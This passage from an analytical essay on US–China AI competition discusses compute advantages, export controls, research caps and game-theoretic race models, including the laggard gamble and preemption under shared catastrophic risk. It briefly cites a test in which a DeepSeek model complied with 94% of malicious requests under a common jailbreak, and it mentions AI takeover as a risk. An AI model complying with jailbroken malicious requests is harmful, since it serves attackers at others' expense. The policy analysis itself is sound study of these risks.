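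*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in China at $10 billion. Chinese companies also use advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries, and the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). It is uncertain whether enforcement will be firm, and Rhodium Group expects, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, that US policy will settle somewhere between strict enforcement and a trade deal with China. This uncertainty is a reason to tie the amount of slowing to the compute ratio, so that American labs could move chips back into research if the ratio fell.

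The third objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident. Parrack's point about numbers partly answers this, since the US could still run nine times as much AI as China if their models were equally capable. The point would be less reassuring if China's models were clearly better, because nine weaker systems may not find a software flaw that one stronger system can exploit.

The better answer is probably that the US could recover. If China got three months ahead, an American lab that moved all its spare compute back into research would progress 1.87 times as fast as China and could catch up in about three and a half months. That assumes the US notices in time, which it might not if China kept its best models secret. It also assumes that China's lead doesn't speed up China's own research, though it could through recursive self-improvement.

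### Who would spend the surplus

The US's nine-to-one compute advantage is split among competing companies, and each would rather use its chips to get ahead. In the standard public-good model, the five American developers together fell well short of the efficient amount of safety. Parrack's surplus shows that the country has enough compute for more safety work, but the companies would still need an incentive or a requirement to do it.

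One way to spend the lead on safety is to cap capability research. In Dean and Larsen's example, an American company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. If its Chinese rival stayed at 64%, the American company's research compute would drop from 3.5 times the rival's to 1.04 times. Dean and Larsen also estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. At 15%, the American company would have about 0.82 times the rival's research compute and 0.91 times the rival's speed, so its lead would shrink by only about one month a year.

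Most of the freed compute in this example goes to serving customers rather than to safety. The share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the shares for safeguard classifiers and for research that doesn't advance capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%. Dean and Larsen think a year's delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want the time used to set up a more durable policy.

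The benefit of the surplus also depends on the kind of safety it is spent on. If the 12 units of compute in the two-developer example were divided nine to one, the US would have 10.8 and China 1.2. With a weight of 0.5, shared research would reach 5.4 units, all supplied by the US. A weakest-link good couldn't rise above 0.6 units, however much the US spent at home.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

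In May 2026, four months before Amodei's call to slow down, his company, Anthropic, argued that the US should extend its lead. *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for that year, by which time Anthropic expects AI to be transforming society. In the first, the US has tightened export controls, disrupted distillation and sped up the use of AI in democracies, which then set the rules for AI. In the second, the US has left the loopholes open, and Chinese companies have caught up or moved ahead, partly by using American compute. Anthropic thinks that acting now could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

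Anthropic's main fear is that an authoritarian government would use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. It also argues that a close race between Chinese and American labs would harm safety, because companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects talks with China about safety to go better when the US is well ahead.

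Its evidence is mostly about trailing labs. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. These figures show that trailing labs take fewer precautions, but not that American companies would take more with a longer lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that keep chips from its competitors.

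Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. This objection is in tension with its safety argument. A longer lead makes the leader more careful in the 2013 race model, which has a finish line, but can make the leader less careful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has none.

Parrack wants to use part of the US compute lead for safety. Anthropic wants to increase that lead through tighter export controls, which would also make more compute available for Parrack's plan. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the US about 11 times China's compute.

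### How China might respond

Trying to build a large lead could make the race worse. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the US obtained an overwhelming advantage, and argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. *Please don't win the AI race* makes the point by asking Americans to imagine the roles reversed, with China roughly six months ahead in public models, the true gap unknown and few informants left. It concludes that pushing to win would be a catastrophic mistake even if American superintelligence were certain to be safe.

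In the 2013 race model, doubling the lead improves safety only if enmity less than doubles. If the lead grew from two months to four, but export controls and talk of dominance raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.50 to 0.44. Nobody has measured how much export controls raise enmity, and China might compete just as hard without them.

A wide lead could also make an agreement harder to reach. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the US should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) is more optimistic about American pacing, but also says that the US must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

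### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study what the laggard does when two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. The states' knowledge grows partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, use a version it understands well, or use a more capable version that it understands less. Using the more capable version makes the state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

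A laggard that is far behind gives up because it couldn't win even by cutting corners. A developer that is level with the leader can hope to win without taking the biggest risks. The dangerous laggard is in between, where it can win only by cutting corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares it to a runner who is a little too far behind to win honestly. If enmity is high, this laggard takes the risk, and the shared risk then falls when it catches up.

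A simplified calculation shows how much enmity matters. Suppose that if the laggard holds back, the leader wins safely, which is worth 1 − *e* to the laggard, where *e* is enmity. If the laggard gambles, there is a 30% chance of a disaster worth zero to both. If there is no disaster, the laggard wins with some probability, and otherwise the leader wins.

| Enmity | Chance of winning at which the laggard gambles |
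| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Never |
| 0.5 | Above 43% |
| 0.8 | Above 11% |
| 0.9 | Above 5% |

Between two hostile countries, the danger could rise as the lead grows from very small to moderate, then fall if the lead becomes very large. It is unclear whether Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months would be large enough to reduce the danger. That would depend on China's chance of winning by cutting corners, which easy copying would keep high.

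The leader's advantage can also fail to produce safety. A leader that expects the laggard to gamble may deploy early, partly to stop the laggard from deploying something worse. It may also respond to better safety research by using a more capable and dangerous version, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can cancel or reverse the benefit of a safety improvement. The reversal stops once the technology is safe enough, and it stops sooner when enmity is high. Riskier deployment could therefore offset some of the safety gained by spending the surplus as Parrack wants, unless a rule also limits what companies deploy.

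### Why shared ruin may not deter either side

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the two countries may not hold back even if the possible disaster is terrible. In Tan's model, whoever deploys artificial general intelligence first takes nearly the whole prize, and a failure ruins both sides, whichever of them caused it.

In a simplified version, suppose deploying lowers a side's payoff by 10 and succeeds 80% of the time. Success is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other. If deployment fails, each side loses 1,000.

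- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10, or −130.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 1,000, or −200.

Both numbers are very bad, but deploying first is better by 70. The expected loss of 200 appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the difference would still be 70 if the disaster caused a loss of 2,000 or 10,000. The "suicide region" is Tan's term for the conditions in which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this example, it covers prizes worth between 12.5 and 262.5. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the upper end to 512.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because they don't change the value of the prize.

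The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same chance of failure. If both countries could wait, each would compare −130 with zero and wait. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first, but replies that the model describes countries that haven't started racing. A secure lead could temporarily put the leader back in that position. If China couldn't deploy for another year, the US would not need to pre-empt it and would have good reason to spend the time on safety work.

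The incentive to deploy first also depends on beliefs about who is safer. If the US thought that a Chinese deployment would fail 50% of the time, it would value letting China go first at −500, and its estimated gain from deploying first would rise from 70 to 370. A worse disaster would then give the US more reason to hurry. This is one danger of arguing that democracies must lead because their labs are more careful.

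The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything may be too strong. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers are more focused on efficient models and wide adoption than on reaching AGI first. If coming second were worth a lot, each country would have less reason to pre-empt the other.

One of Tan's two remedies, sharing the prize, would make that true by design. In the example, neither side would gain by going first if the winner promised the loser about 44% of the prize. The other is to make whoever deploys liable for the harm to both sides, which eliminates the suicide region in Tan's model. Tan argues that the threat of liability could deter even though nobody could enforce it after an existential disaster. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and no court could easily collect such a sum from a state, so prize-sharing looks more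 practical between countries.

The leader could also share knowledge before anyone wins. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain by keeping to it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard, so the US could end up with a lead at which the pact wouldn't work.
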